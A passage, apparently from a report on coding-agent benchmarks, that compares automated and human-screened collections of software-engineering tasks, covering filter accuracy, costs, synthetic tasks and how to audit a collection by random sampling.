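| From a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Project runs, and a test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 |
| Language models judge the issue clear | 33,049 |
| Same test results in three reruns | 32,079 |

Installation cost about $1,900 in model calls, or six cents per final task, and the builds took about 26,400 hours of machine time. Running an agent once over the whole collection would cost far more, about $105,000 at the median price on Verified Mini.

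The check for unclear issues is the weakest. Badertdinov and colleagues tested their filters on the 1,699 tasks that human developers had screened for SWE-bench Verified. Of the tasks their chosen prompt flagged as underspecified, 83% were ones the developers had also judged underspecified, but it caught only 10% of all such tasks. The full pipeline keeps a task only if three models approve it, which should catch more. It removed 20% of its candidates at this stage, while the published accuracy figures imply that the developers found about 38% of their tasks underspecified.

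Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks based on pull requests without a linked issue, with problem statements written by a language model. In a check of 509 of these statements, 23% revealed some implementation details and 2.4% gave away the solution. They describe this collection as lower-confidence training material.

Smaller automated collections can be more practical for evaluation. *RepoLaunch* (2026) has 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories, while an earlier multilingual set built by hand has 300 tasks from 41. Some of the pull requests in *RepoLaunch* date from July and August 2026, so models trained before then can't have seen those fixes.

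Synthetic tasks don't each require a new issue. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a method that learns from real bug fixes and generates new tasks with working tests. Badertdinov and colleagues caution that synthetic tasks may lack the noise and ambiguity of real issue reports. If many synthetic tasks are variants of one original, they also provide far less information than the same number of independent tasks.

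Pooling existing benchmarks yields fewer usable tasks than their combined total. *RealSWE* (2026) started with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 731 public tasks in Pro, but kept only 381. Only 19 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, which was also considered, would have qualified. A set drawn from Verified and Pro can also contain the faults that OpenAI found in both.

There is little direct evidence that automated collections rank agents the same way human-screened sets do. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models three times each on 300 of their tasks, mainly to check that the tasks were suitable for training. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 25.2%, but four models scored between 17.0% and 19.2%, a range of about one standard error. Even a perfect human-screened set could easily put those four in a different order. A useful test would be to run the same agents on both kinds of set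 and check whether their ranks differ by more than chance would produce.

Until such tests exist, an evaluator can have experts review a random sample of a large collection. If they find 30 faulty tasks among 100 sampled, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole collection is 22% to 40%. The sample must be random because reviewing only the tasks that models fail, as OpenAI's audit of Verified did, finds faults efficiently but cannot show how common they are in the whole set.
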